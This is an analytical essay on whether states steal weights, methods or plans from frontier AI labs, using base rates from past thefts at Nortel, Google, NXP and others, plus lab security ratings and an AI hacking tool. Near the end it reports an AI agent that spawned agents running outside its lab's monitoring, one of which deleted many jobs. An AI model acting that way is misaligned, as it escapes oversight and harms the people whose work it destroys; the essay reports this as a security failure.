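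On October 1, 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) that a group it calls TA419 had been posing as people from the American AI world. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reports that in February the group impersonated a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for comments on the military's use of Claude. In July it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited experts to join an invented AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls.

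If someone replied to the July emails, the group sent a link that led through several websites to a fake Microsoft sign-in window. The emails themselves did not ask for passwords. The sign-in would seem normal to a victim who entered a password and completed the usual second check, but the attackers captured the record that keeps a user signed in. That record could let them into the account without repeating either step.

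TA419 approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint concluded that the group was interested in how the United States makes policy, not in stealing technology (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The targets support that reading, since they worked at think tanks, universities and law firms, which do not keep model weights. The group had been targeting experts on defense and foreign policy since at least April 2025, so its clients may simply have added AI to the subjects they wanted to follow. Another group that Proofpoint links to China similarly targeted trade experts in July and August 2025, when trade was the pressing issue between the US and Chinese governments (The Hacker News, 2025).

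Proofpoint based the link to China on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. It did not directly tie the emails to the Chinese government or report that anyone had fallen for them. If the group works for Beijing, the case is good evidence that Beijing has been interested in American AI policy since at least February 2026. The group's use of an Anthropic employee's name is not enough to count the case as an attempt on Anthropic.

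### Why a state might not bother to steal weights

The best argument that states have little interest in stealing weights is that they may have easier ways to get most of what the weights would give them.

Distillation is one way to get what labs hold without breaking in. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, describes it as a cheap way to improve weaker models, and Just Security argues that the companies responsible have faced almost no consequences. A government caught breaking into a lab would risk sanctions and a diplomatic crisis. It can also download open-weight models, read published papers and encourage companies at home to hire the labs' researchers, who legally take a great deal of knowledge with them. If it only wants to use a leading model, it can open an account under a false name. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that suspected state-sponsored groups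 had used Claude in cyber operations.

Stolen weights are also useless without chips to run them. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 cited by Just Security. If the Chinese government stole a model and wanted to offer it to hundreds of millions of people, it would have to take the chips from other work.

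The weights go out of date too. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag behind the best American models at about seven months, so a stolen copy of a released model might stay ahead of China's own models for only about that long. Planning the theft, moving several terabytes without raising an alarm and getting the model to run on different hardware would use up some of that time, so a government might reasonably decide to wait instead.

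This argument is convincing for companies, which can make the competitive product they need by distilling, but less so for intelligence agencies. An agency that uses Claude through an account exposes its activity to Anthropic, an American company that says it disrupted the operations it found. With a stolen copy, the agency could work in private and nobody could cut off its access.

An agency would not need many chips for this either. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so a three-terabyte model would fit on three servers, or 24 chips. Forty copies would need fewer than a thousand chips. That is a lot of equipment, but it is well within China's means. US officials say China has also obtained restricted American chips through smugglers. The shortage of chips limits how widely a state could use a stolen model more than whether it could use one.

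### What a state cannot get another way

Nobody can distill a model that has not been released, because distillation requires its answers. Labs use their newest models internally before selling them, and a stolen copy of one of those models would give the longest advantage. Because weights lose their value quickly, a state has reason to steal them early. If a model were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, a few months of exclusive access could be very valuable to a government, even if everyone had something similar by the end of the year.

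Training methods are also harder to replace. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without revealing how the lab produced them. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model remains useful for later models. It is most useful to a country with too few chips, such as China, even though the same shortage makes stolen weights less useful there. Some methods leak through published papers and employees who change jobs, but a lab's best ones may take a long time to get out.

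Nothing can substitute for a lab's plans. A government might want to know when a lab will release its next model, what the model can do and what the lab has promised the Pentagon. It could not learn this through distillation, but it might through an executive's account or a microphone in a conference room. That is why the allegations against Alfozan are so sensitive even though he is not accused of taking weights.

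The argument that states have little interest in theft therefore applies mainly to the weights of released models. If states mostly want methods and plans, for which d is lower, premise 2 is harder to believe. Governments would find such secrets useful, but that does not show they have tried to steal them, and there is still little public evidence of attempts.

The argument about chips also fits China better than some other countries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have been buying advanced American chips with US government approval, but they have far fewer experienced AI researchers than the United States or China. Weights and know-how may be scarcer for them than computing power. But they can offer money and partnerships, so they may have less need to steal.

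The appeal of theft relative to distillation could change quickly. In their September advisory, the three US agencies recommended that labs detect suspected distillers, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those users receive without telling them. If that works, Chinese companies will learn less from each exchange and will not know which answers to trust. Breaking into a lab would then appeal more to anyone who had been relying on distillation, including a government that had seen no need to steal weights.

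## State theft from other technology industries as a base rate

Bayes' rule needs a starting estimate as well as a value for d. When d is low, the lack of confirmed breaches barely changes that estimate, so two people who disagree about the threat do so mostly because their starting estimates differed. A base rate, meaning how often something happens in a comparable group, is a less arbitrary starting estimate. If states had stolen important secrets from a third of comparable companies within a few years, a third would be a reasonable first guess for an AI lab, and anyone who thought labs were unusual could adjust it.

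AI labs are too few and too young to supply a base rate. States have wanted technology from makers of network equipment, chips and aircraft engines for much longer, and a good deal is publicly known about some of the thefts.

### Five thefts

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone and internet equipment, was worth about US$250 billion at its peak in 2000. That year hackers got into its network. They used the passwords of seven senior executives to download technical papers, research reports and employees' emails, according to *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012). Brian Shields, a security adviser at the company, discovered them in 2004. Global News' *Inside the Chinese military attack on Nortel* (2020) reports that he traced 1,488 stolen documents to China. The hackers had taken 779 of them through the chief executive's account in seven hours one Saturday. Those files included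 source code and an analysis of a lost sale, according to Pearson (2020), in *Did a Chinese Hack Kill Canada's Greatest Tech Company*.

Shields said Nortel changed the executives' passwords and did little else. In 2009, the year the company went bankrupt, he found hidden software on its laptops that was sending data to servers near Beijing, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012). The public learned of the intrusion in February 2012, when Shields told The Wall Street Journal. No government has formally blamed anyone. An unnamed Canadian intelligence expert told Global News that the evidence against China was "indisputable", but Bloomberg's 2020 investigation, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Collapse of Nortel and the Rise of Huawei*, found that no one knows who did it.

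Google told the public much sooner. It detected an intruder in mid-December 2009 and announced the attack on January 12, 2010, in a blog post titled *A new approach to China*. The security company McAfee, which named the campaign Operation Aurora, dated its start to about June 2009, according to Security Magazine. The intruders took intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. Google said the attack came from China and that it would stop censoring its search results there, but did not directly accuse the Chinese government. *Google's New Approach* (Villeneuve, 2010), written the next day, described the government's role as unclear.

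American prosecutors allege that Chinese intelligence officers used both hackers and recruited employees to steal from aircraft-engine suppliers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, officers from the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security directed break-ins from at least January 2010 to May 2015. The targets were a French aerospace company and several American firms that made parts for the same new airliner engine. A Chinese state-owned company was developing a comparable engine, and analysts later connected the thefts to the C919, a Chinese passenger jet.

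In January 2014 an employee at the French company's office in Suzhou allegedly infected one of its computers with malware from his Chinese handler. A month later, foreign law enforcement warned the company about malware on its systems. The office's head of IT and security, who was allegedly working for the same service, tipped off the hackers. That day, the hackers had an internet domain that could have exposed them deleted. An Oregon supplier found and removed the hackers' malware in May 2015.

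The Justice Department announced the charges on October 30, 2018. The case number begins with 13, which normally means that a federal case was opened in 2013, so prosecutors had probably known about some of the hacking for five years. The charges name individual intelligence officers, a far more specific attribution than in the other four cases. But Dark Reading's *DoJ Charges 10 Chinese Nationals in Elaborate Cyberespionage Case* notes that none of the accused was in US custody. No trial is known to have followed. In a related case, a jury convicted another officer of the Jiangsu branch, Yanjun Xu, in 2021 of trying to steal aviation secrets.

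Chimera, a hacking group that researchers link to China, stole chip designs from the Dutch chipmaker NXP. The group had access from late 2017 until early 2020. It might have stayed longer if investigators had not found the intrusion through Chimera's hack of the Dutch airline Transavia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. The newspaper NRC revealed the theft in November 2023. NXP then confirmed it and said it had not told the public because it saw little risk of anyone using the data to copy its designs, according to SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) names China as the suspected sponsor and records no known response from the Dutch government.

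F5 sells equipment that directs and protects traffic on large companies' networks. According to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal (2025), people briefed by F5 said hackers got in late in 2023 through F5 software that the company had left exposed to the internet. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year, a common way to wait until a victim's logs have been deleted. F5 discovered them on August 9, 2025. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed on October 15, F5 blamed a "nation-state threat actor" and said the intruders had taken source code and details of flaws it was still fixing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also blamed an actor tied to a state, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). Neither F5 nor the agency named a country, but Bloomberg's anonymous sources named China, which called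 the accusation groundless.

### How long the public waited

| Victim | Break-in | Discovery | First public report | Years from break-in to report | Who revealed it | Has the victim, a government or a court blamed a state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel | 2000 | 2004 | February 2012 | About 12 | Former employee, through a newspaper | No |
| Google | About June 2009 | December 2009 | January 2010 | 0.6 | Google | Arguably |
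| Engine suppliers | January 2010 or earlier | February 2014 (French firm) | October 2018 | 8.8 | US prosecutors | Yes, in untried charges |
| NXP | Late 2017 | Early 2020 | November 2023 | About 6 | Newspaper | No |
| F5 | Late 2023 | August 2025 | October 2025 | About 2 | F5 | Yes, without naming a country |

The median time from break-in to first public report is about six years. Most of that lag came after the victim or someone else had discovered the theft. The median time from break-in to discovery was a little over two years, and the median from discovery to the first public report was nearly four.

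Six years is an uncertain estimate, though. If the five cases were a random sample, there would be a one in 16 chance that all of them fell on the same side of the true median. Even the full range, from seven months to 12 years, would therefore contain the true median only about 94% of the time.

The sample is not random, either. It leaves out recent thefts that have yet to come to light, which makes publication look faster than it is. But people remember an intruder who hid for a decade, so a list of well-known cases probably has too many like Nortel, which would make publication look slower.

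ChatGPT came out four years ago, so the relevant comparison is what an observer would have known four years into each theft. The thefts from Google and F5 were already public by then. Nortel had no publicly reported breach in early 2004, shortly before Shields found one. The engine suppliers had none in January 2014, a month before the French company was warned. NXP had none in late 2021, although it had known about the theft for well over a year.

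An observer who took four years of silence as a sign of safety would therefore have been wrong about three of the five companies. Hackers had stolen from all five, so we can't use this 60% to estimate how often silence is misleading. For that, we would also need to count the silent companies that hackers hadn't stolen from.

The table also shows the time until a breach was reported, and a report is a lower bar than confirmation that a state was responsible. The Nortel and NXP cases are still unconfirmed by the definition used for AI labs, because no victim, government or court has tied them to a state. Only the engine supplier and F5 cases clearly meet that definition, and the engine supplier case rests on charges that prosecutors have not proved. Comparing the labs' record with other industries is misleading if newspaper reports about suspected Chinese hackers count for chipmakers but not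 for labs.

### The companies that Google warned

Operation Aurora is also a rare case that shows how many victims disclose an attack once they know about it. Google said it had found that the same attackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies, and that it was notifying them, so those companies did not have to discover the attacks themselves.

About a year later, only Adobe, Juniper Networks and Rackspace had confirmed that the attackers had targeted them, according to iTnews' *HBGary emails out Morgan Stanley as Aurora victim*. Press reports had named a few more, including Yahoo and Northrop Grumman. If the attackers targeted 20 companies besides Google, 15% had confirmed it. eWeek reported that later estimates put the number of victims as high as 200, which would make the share 1.5%. The figure of 200 came from an executive at Terremark, which sells security services, and may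 include victims of similar attacks by other groups.

The public learned about the attack on Morgan Stanley only because the activist group Anonymous stole emails from HBGary, a security firm that had seen the bank's internal report on it. The same emails named the chemical company DuPont as another victim, according to eWeek's *HBGary E-mail Says DuPont Hit by China's Operation Aurora Attack*. TechCentral.ie's *Morgan Stanley named as victim of Aurora hacks* suggests that the scale of the campaign might never have come out if Google had not gone public first.

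The earlier estimate put the publication step of d between 0.2 and 0.6. The 15 percent of targeted companies that disclosed is just below that range. The share of actual victims that disclosed could be higher, because some of the 20 may have been targeted without losing anything. But disclosure was also unusually easy for these companies, because Google had already taken most of the embarrassment. The Aurora figures make the lower half of the range more believable than the upper half, at least for 2010.

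### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

The five companies are well-known examples because thefts from them became public, so they can't show how common state theft is. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many companies held something valuable and for how many years.

The estimated rate of theft can vary widely depending on how many companies are counted. Five thefts over 25 years would be one per 100 company-years if 20 companies were counted, and one per 10,000 if 2,000 were. Adding more famous cases would not settle which rate is closer to the truth.

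Professional intrusion investigators face a version of this problem. *Operation Shady RAT*, a 2011 paper from McAfee, argues that every sizable company with valuable secrets had been compromised or would be shortly, and that most victims rarely find out. Its author had seen many unpublished intrusions, which is good evidence that they were common. But companies usually call an investigator when they suspect a break-in, so investigators see few of the companies that haven't had one. McAfee also sold protection against the threat. And the prediction that the remaining companies would be compromised "shortly" can't be refuted, because it sets no deadline.

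### Fixing the list first

A better method is to choose the companies before looking for thefts, by a criterion unrelated to theft. For example, one could take the ten largest chip companies by revenue in 2015, define state-linked theft, then search equally hard for cases at each company. The base rate would be the share of all ten, including those with no documented case, that had a publicly documented theft by 2026.

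Nobody appears to have published such a count, and the available sources are not enough to complete one. Even listing the ten companies takes some judgment. Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix, Qualcomm, Micron and Texas Instruments were clearly among them in 2015, but the lower places differ between rankings, and NXP's depends on whether its revenue includes that of Freescale, an American chipmaker it bought that December. A partial search found four candidates, all doubtful.

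| Company | Publicly documented case | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | In 2018 US prosecutors charged three people and two companies, one of them owned by the Chinese state, over stolen memory-chip secrets | The other company pleaded guilty, but a judge acquitted the state-owned one in 2024 |
| Broadcom | In 2020 a court convicted Hao Zhang of economic espionage over wireless-chip technology, some of it from Avago, which later took Broadcom's name | The conviction concerns whom he meant to benefit, and the theft took place before 2015 |
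| NXP | Chimera stole chip designs between 2017 and 2020 | No official attribution; may not belong in the top ten |
| Intel | Press reports list it as a victim of Operation Aurora | Intel disclosed an attack in January 2010 but knew of no link to Google's; too early in any case |

A search of American sources may miss cases at the other companies. South Korean prosecutors, for example, have charged former Samsung employees with taking memory-chip technology to Chinese firms. Counting these cases as state theft would require judging whether those firms are close enough to the Chinese state. The rule for what counts also has to cover more than hacking. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes Chinese economic espionage as a mix of cyber intrusions, insider theft and technology transfer disguised as collaboration.

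None of the four entries clearly qualifies under the definition used for the labs. A looser rule that accepts suspected state links or thieves who meant to benefit a state would include Micron, Broadcom and NXP, but not Intel, because its case came before the list began. Three companies over the 11 years from 2016 to 2026 gives a rate of three in 110 company-years, or about 0.027 per company per year.

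If labs had the same rate, five labs over four years would have an average of 0.55 documented cases, with a 58% chance of none. If a full search doubled the count to six companies, the chance of none would still be 34%. The absence of documented cases at the labs would therefore be unsurprising even if states stole from them as often as from the largest chipmakers. This comparison does not need a value for d, because it compares two public records, but it assumes that thefts are about equally likely to become public in both industries.

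The looser definition also adds a case to the labs' record. A jury found that Linwei Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state when he took Google's chip secrets, which is essentially what the court found about Hao Zhang, so a definition that includes Zhang must also include Ding. The labs then have one case, compared with about half a case expected at the chip industry's rate. Under the strict definition, neither industry has a securely established case. The numbers are far too small to show that the rates are equal, but the labs don't look safer than the chipmakers under either definition.

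### What larger collections contain

Larger collections of cases could in principle replace this hand count. The best-known one, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, lists 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to February 2023. Among the incidents where CSIS could identify the actor and intent, 54% targeted commercial technology, 46% involved hacking, and 49% directly involved Chinese military or government employees.

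The list is good evidence that states have been stealing commercial technology for a long time, but it is much less useful for estimating a rate. It leaves out espionage against other countries, so neither Nortel nor NXP appears. It also excludes espionage against American companies inside China, smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. An earlier edition, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), listed 152 cases and had similar exclusions.

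The entries also differ in scope. One covers Google and more than 30 other companies, another covers 72 organizations, and another covers a single engineer who took paint formulas. The engine-supplier campaign seems to appear twice, once for the charges in October 2018 and again a year later under the name of the C919. The total of 224 therefore can't be converted into a rate of theft per company.

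CSIS says the list is incomplete and probably understates the problem. It also warns that the rise in cases after 2009 could reflect more spying or just more reporting. The same doubt applies to the sharp dip CSIS notes after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial espionage. Many entries are dated by an arrest or a report. If thefts often take years to come out, a dip in 2016 may reflect a change in what officials chose to announce that year as much as a change in what China was stealing.

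The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker has the same limitation. It lists the NXP theft under November 2023, when the newspaper story appeared, although the hackers had left more than three years earlier. A researcher using the tracker to count incidents by year would find none at NXP for 2018, when the theft was under way.

Political scientists have also built datasets of cyber incidents, such as the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data, which records publicly known operations between pairs of rival states. It is useful for studying whether hacking makes governments retaliate. Like the other collections, it covers only incidents, so it leaves out companies that nobody attacked. Researchers could combine any of these collections with a fixed list of companies, provided they also searched elsewhere for incidents missing from the collection.

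### How comparable the labs are

A deeper objection to any such rate is the reference class problem. Every company belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, and no formula determines which group is the right one. A frontier lab is a young software company, which suggests a low rate of state theft, but it also holds technology that governments consider vital to their security. So did the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union had several spies inside it. Large chip and engine makers are a compromise between young software companies and the Manhattan Project. The best anyone can do is describe how labs differ from these makers and whether each difference raises or lowers the estimate.

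AI labs are younger than companies in these other industries, which probably makes theft easier, because companies that grow very fast tend to hire people and build systems before they have worked out how to secure them. It also leaves less time for old thefts to come to light. For both reasons, the lack of confirmed breaches at the labs is less reassuring than it would be at Intel, although Nortel, which was over a century old, shows that age does not guarantee good security.

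There are also fewer leading AI labs than companies in these other industries. A state that wants the best AI models has only about five labs to target, so each lab probably faces more attempts than a typical chip company does. But even at a high rate of theft, five companies would produce few cases in total, so the lack of confirmed breaches is more likely to be due to chance. The hackers who wanted an engine could also target many small suppliers. The nearest equivalents for a lab are its cloud providers and contractors, and a theft from one of those might never become public, or might be reported without naming the lab.

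Public attention, on the other hand, makes a discovered theft more likely to come out at an AI lab than it was at NXP, because reporters cover the labs constantly and their employees talk. Google in 2010 may be the closest match among the five, since it was famous, technically skilled and willing to name the country the attack came from. But the 20 companies it warned also included large, well-known firms, and most of them kept quiet.

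Since December 2023, American securities rules have required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents promptly, and F5 made its filing under that requirement. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and now has a similar duty, so its silence from now on will be somewhat more informative than it was in the past. But each company judges for itself whether an incident is material, and the Justice Department can allow a delay when disclosure would endanger national security, as it did for F5 in September 2025. The theft of a frontier model would be an obvious candidate for such a delay.

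AI labs have been more open about their research than companies that make chips or engines, so governments have had less need to steal it. This openness should lower the rate of theft, but mostly for methods that are already a year or two old.

Stolen technologies also differ in how easily a thief can use them. A chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip, which fits NXP's explanation for its silence. The C919 still flies with Western engines, years after the alleged thefts from their suppliers. Model weights need only suitable computers, so they should be more tempting than a design that takes a decade to turn into a product. But they also lose their value much faster, so a five-year campaign like the one against the engine suppliers would be a poor way to get them.

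Finally, because weights come as a very large file, thefts of weights should fail more often, and be discovered more often, than thefts like those from Nortel or NXP. Large thefts can still succeed. The CSIS list includes 614 gigabytes taken from a US Navy contractor in 2018, and 10 to 20 terabytes from an unclassified Defense Department network in 2006. A well-run lab today should watch its outgoing traffic more closely than the Pentagon watched that network. But a lab's research notes, product plans and training methods are about as easy to steal as Nortel's documents were, so the older industries remain a fair guide for those.

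## Signs other than a confirmed breach

People who give little weight to the lack of confirmed breaches face a serious objection. If they explain every quiet year by saying that states are good at hiding, a confirmed breach would make them more certain that the threat is high, but no observation could show them that it is low. Anyone who puts d at about 0.1 for network intrusions, and close to zero for secrets passed on in conversation, is open to this objection.

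Skeptics have criticized warnings of cyber threats before. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of George Mason University's Mercatus Center compared American warnings about cyberattacks with the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. They argued that in both cases officials raised the alarm without publishing their evidence, and journalists repeated claims from anonymous sources. They also described a growing industry that profited from the alarm. They wanted officials to declassify evidence and to stop treating espionage, crime and war as a single threat.

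Their skepticism has held up better for mass-casualty cyberattacks than for espionage. Some officials warned of such attacks, but none has happened. Espionage turned out to be common, and in 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. If warnings about AI labs follow the same pattern, the claims about theft may prove more accurate than the claims about the catastrophes that would follow.

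Many of the people who warn about state threats to the labs also gain from alarm. Security companies sell protection, agencies want larger budgets, and labs want policies that hold back their Chinese competitors. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that China has stayed close behind because the United States tolerated distillation and evasion of its export controls, and that acting now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Fear of Chinese theft helps that case. These interests don't make the warnings false, but a warning that someone would have issued whether or not the threat was serious is weaker evidence than an admission that embarrasses whoever makes it.

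The objection works against anyone who explains every observation as stealth, but not against someone who can say in advance what would lower their estimate of the threat. By conservation of expected evidence, if seeing a sign would raise that estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate at least a little.

The threat would look lower if several labs let outside investigators search their networks thoroughly and the investigators found no intruders. It would also look lower if files leaked from a state's hackers contained no sign of interest in the labs. In February 2024, someone published internal files from i-Soon, a contractor that hacked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The main news reports on the files described foreign governments and telecommunications companies as targets, not frontier labs. This is only slight evidence of a low threat, because i-Soon was one contractor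 among many and much of the material was older than ChatGPT.

Four other kinds of evidence are already available, and each could have pointed either way.

| Evidence | What a high threat predicts | What a low threat predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The labs' defenses | A capable state could get past them | They would stop most state attacks |
| State hackers' results elsewhere | Break-ins at targets as well protected as a lab | Repeated failure against such targets |
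| Rival models | Copied weights, or abilities that research and distillation can't explain | A lag that research and distillation can explain |
| The behavior of insiders | Costly changes that no public event explains | Ordinary precautions that follow public events |

### The labs' defenses

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the security level that should stop criminal syndicates but not the leading state groups. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* says that the rating came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic also said that it says little in public about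 its security controls because the details would help attackers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an outsider may not credit a lab for a safeguard it keeps secret. An outsider can also miss a secret weakness, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain but does not show that it is too low.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has studied how both companies protect their systems, agrees with the rating. She told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen said that to improve their protection, the labs would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These changes could slow the development of new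 models. She also wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and expert help.

Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, 2026. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes the report's appendix on protecting weights. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine several zero-days (flaws that the software maker does not yet know about). It also wrote that no frontier developer can stop such attackers. The appendix lists ten controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic removed caveats to six of the ten from the public version, without saying which six.

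This admission deserves more weight than the anonymous rating. Anthropic knows its own systems, and it was about to sell shares to the public, so it had little reason to make its security sound worse than it was. Its claim that no other lab does better deserves less weight, because that claim is more convenient for Anthropic and Anthropic knows less about the other labs.

The risk report also describes two failures of oversight. In one, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data or breached the core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran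 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran outside Anthropic's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Neither case involved a state, but both suggest that labs may often fail to notice misuse that does no visible damage.

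Weak defenses show that a state could steal from a lab, not that any state has. They also make the lack of confirmed thefts better evidence that states have not tried very often. Suppose d, the chance that a successful theft is publicly confirmed, is 0.1, and a serious state attempt succeeds 70% of the time against weak defenses but only 10% of the time against strong ones. Each attempt then has a 7% chance of becoming a publicly confirmed theft if defenses are weak, and a 1% chance if they are strong. After 30 attempts, the chance of no confirmed theft is about 11% with weak defenses and 74% with strong ones.

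Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Faisal reports that she also saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security. A skeptic could conclude that executives don't really believe their own warnings, but competition may also explain the mismatch. A lab that slows its research to protect its weights bears the full burden of the delay, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. We should therefore expect labs to spend too little on security even if the threat is high, which makes their spending weaker evidence about the threat than it seems.

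### The break-ins at the CIA and FBI

The New York Times reported, also on December 4, that hackers tied to China were probably behind several recent break-ins at US government agencies. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), officials were quite confident that such hackers had entered a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyze public information. The Jerusalem Post's headline called the systems classified, but Inquisitr describes this one as unclassified. *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) also describes it as unclassified, and adds that the other targets were Agriculture Department networks and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database of criminal records that police across the country use. Officials and experts were less sure that the same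 hackers had hit these two.

The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 to help organizations test their own defenses. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, explains that Artex uses AI agents to automate steps that once needed a person, and that it typically launches many attacks on known flaws that the target's owner has not yet fixed. Microsoft has said that Chinese state-aligned groups use Artex. The developer removed the public code in October, but copies still circulate.

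If the officials are right, it is hard to argue that hackers tied to China lack the skill to break into important American networks. The break-ins are weaker evidence that these hackers could steal a model. An unclassified research system and a database open to police departments nationwide are not obviously harder targets than the place where a lab keeps its weights. Artex works against organizations that have been slow to install updates, but someone stealing weights would have to get from the first compromised computer to the weights and then move several terabytes out. That requires both stealth and depth. Joe Lin, chief executive of the American offensive hacking company Twenty, said that attackers who use such tools gain speed but give up stealth and depth.

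These break-ins came to light quickly, which also gives some support to premise 2. News of Artex came out in the summer, the Times reported the intelligence system breach in November, and by early December officials were confident enough to blame hackers linked to China. If someone used the same noisy methods successfully against a lab, the public might well hear of it within months, though a quieter operation could still stay secret for years. Even in these cases, the link to China comes from unnamed officials, and Beijing denies such accusations in general. That would not be enough for a confirmed state breach under the definition used for the labs.

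Artex may matter more for the number of future attempts. Faisal reports that it lets a small team attack many organizations in quick succession, so a government has less need to choose between spying on agencies and spying on labs. Other attackers benefit too. In September, Anthropic wrote that a method of automated attack it had first documented in a suspected state campaign in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. A sophisticated intrusion at a lab would therefore be less reliable evidence that a state was responsible than it was a few years ago.

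### Traces in rival models

Stolen material might also show up in what a thief builds. The unnamed lab official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work.

A resemblance between two models can prove that one was copied. In 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V as its own work. It could read characters from ancient bamboo strips that a Chinese team had scanned and labeled by hand but never published, and it made the same mistakes as the Chinese team's model. Independent work or published research could hardly have produced the same unusual ability with the same errors. Two of Llama3-V's developers apologized. Anyone could download the Chinese team's model, so copying it did not require a breach.

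Labs can check more directly for stolen weights. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so OpenAI or Anthropic can download one and compare its weights with those of its own models. A company that started from stolen weights and trained them further would probably leave some similarity, although enough retraining could hide it. No lab has announced a match. Labs would have good reason to announce one, since they have been quick to accuse Chinese companies of distillation by name, and theft is a far more damaging accusation. The lack of an announced match is better evidence against theft than the general lack of confirmed breaches, but it covers only stolen weights that end up in a public model, not a copy that an intelligence agency keeps for itself.

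The gap between Chinese and American models is much harder to interpret. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months, and Just Security estimated about seven months. But in June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 roughly level with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that cost about 80% less.

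These estimates are too rough to reveal a theft. If a stolen training method saved a Chinese company two months, an eight-month gap would shrink to six months, and both figures would fit Chhabra's range. Public rankings also leave out models that American labs have not released.

A small gap between Chinese and American models could also have causes other than theft. Chinese companies obtain restricted chips and employ many good researchers, who read the same papers as everyone else. Distillation can explain similarities that might otherwise look suspicious. Even Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to notice theft, attributed the small gap to distillation and the evasion of export controls.

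A stolen copy of the best American model would perform almost exactly as well as the original. A persistent lag of several months between Chinese and American models is therefore mild evidence that no Chinese company is openly selling such a copy.

Restrictions on a model could provide a cleaner test, since nobody can distill a model they can't use. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone. If a Chinese model had then acquired an ability that only those two had, distillation would have been a less convincing explanation, though distillers might have collected answers before the shutoff.

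The closest example is weak evidence of stolen weights. In August, the commentary on Anthropic's risk report suggested that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos 5, which was available only by invitation. This was an opinion, with no measurement behind it. Even if it was right, GLM-5.3 could have been distilled from Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 and which Anthropic had released more widely.

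### What insiders do

People in the labs and government know things the public does not, and their behavior may reveal some of it. In August 2025 OpenAI put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of its corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces" in its offices, according to Constantin. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 that includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

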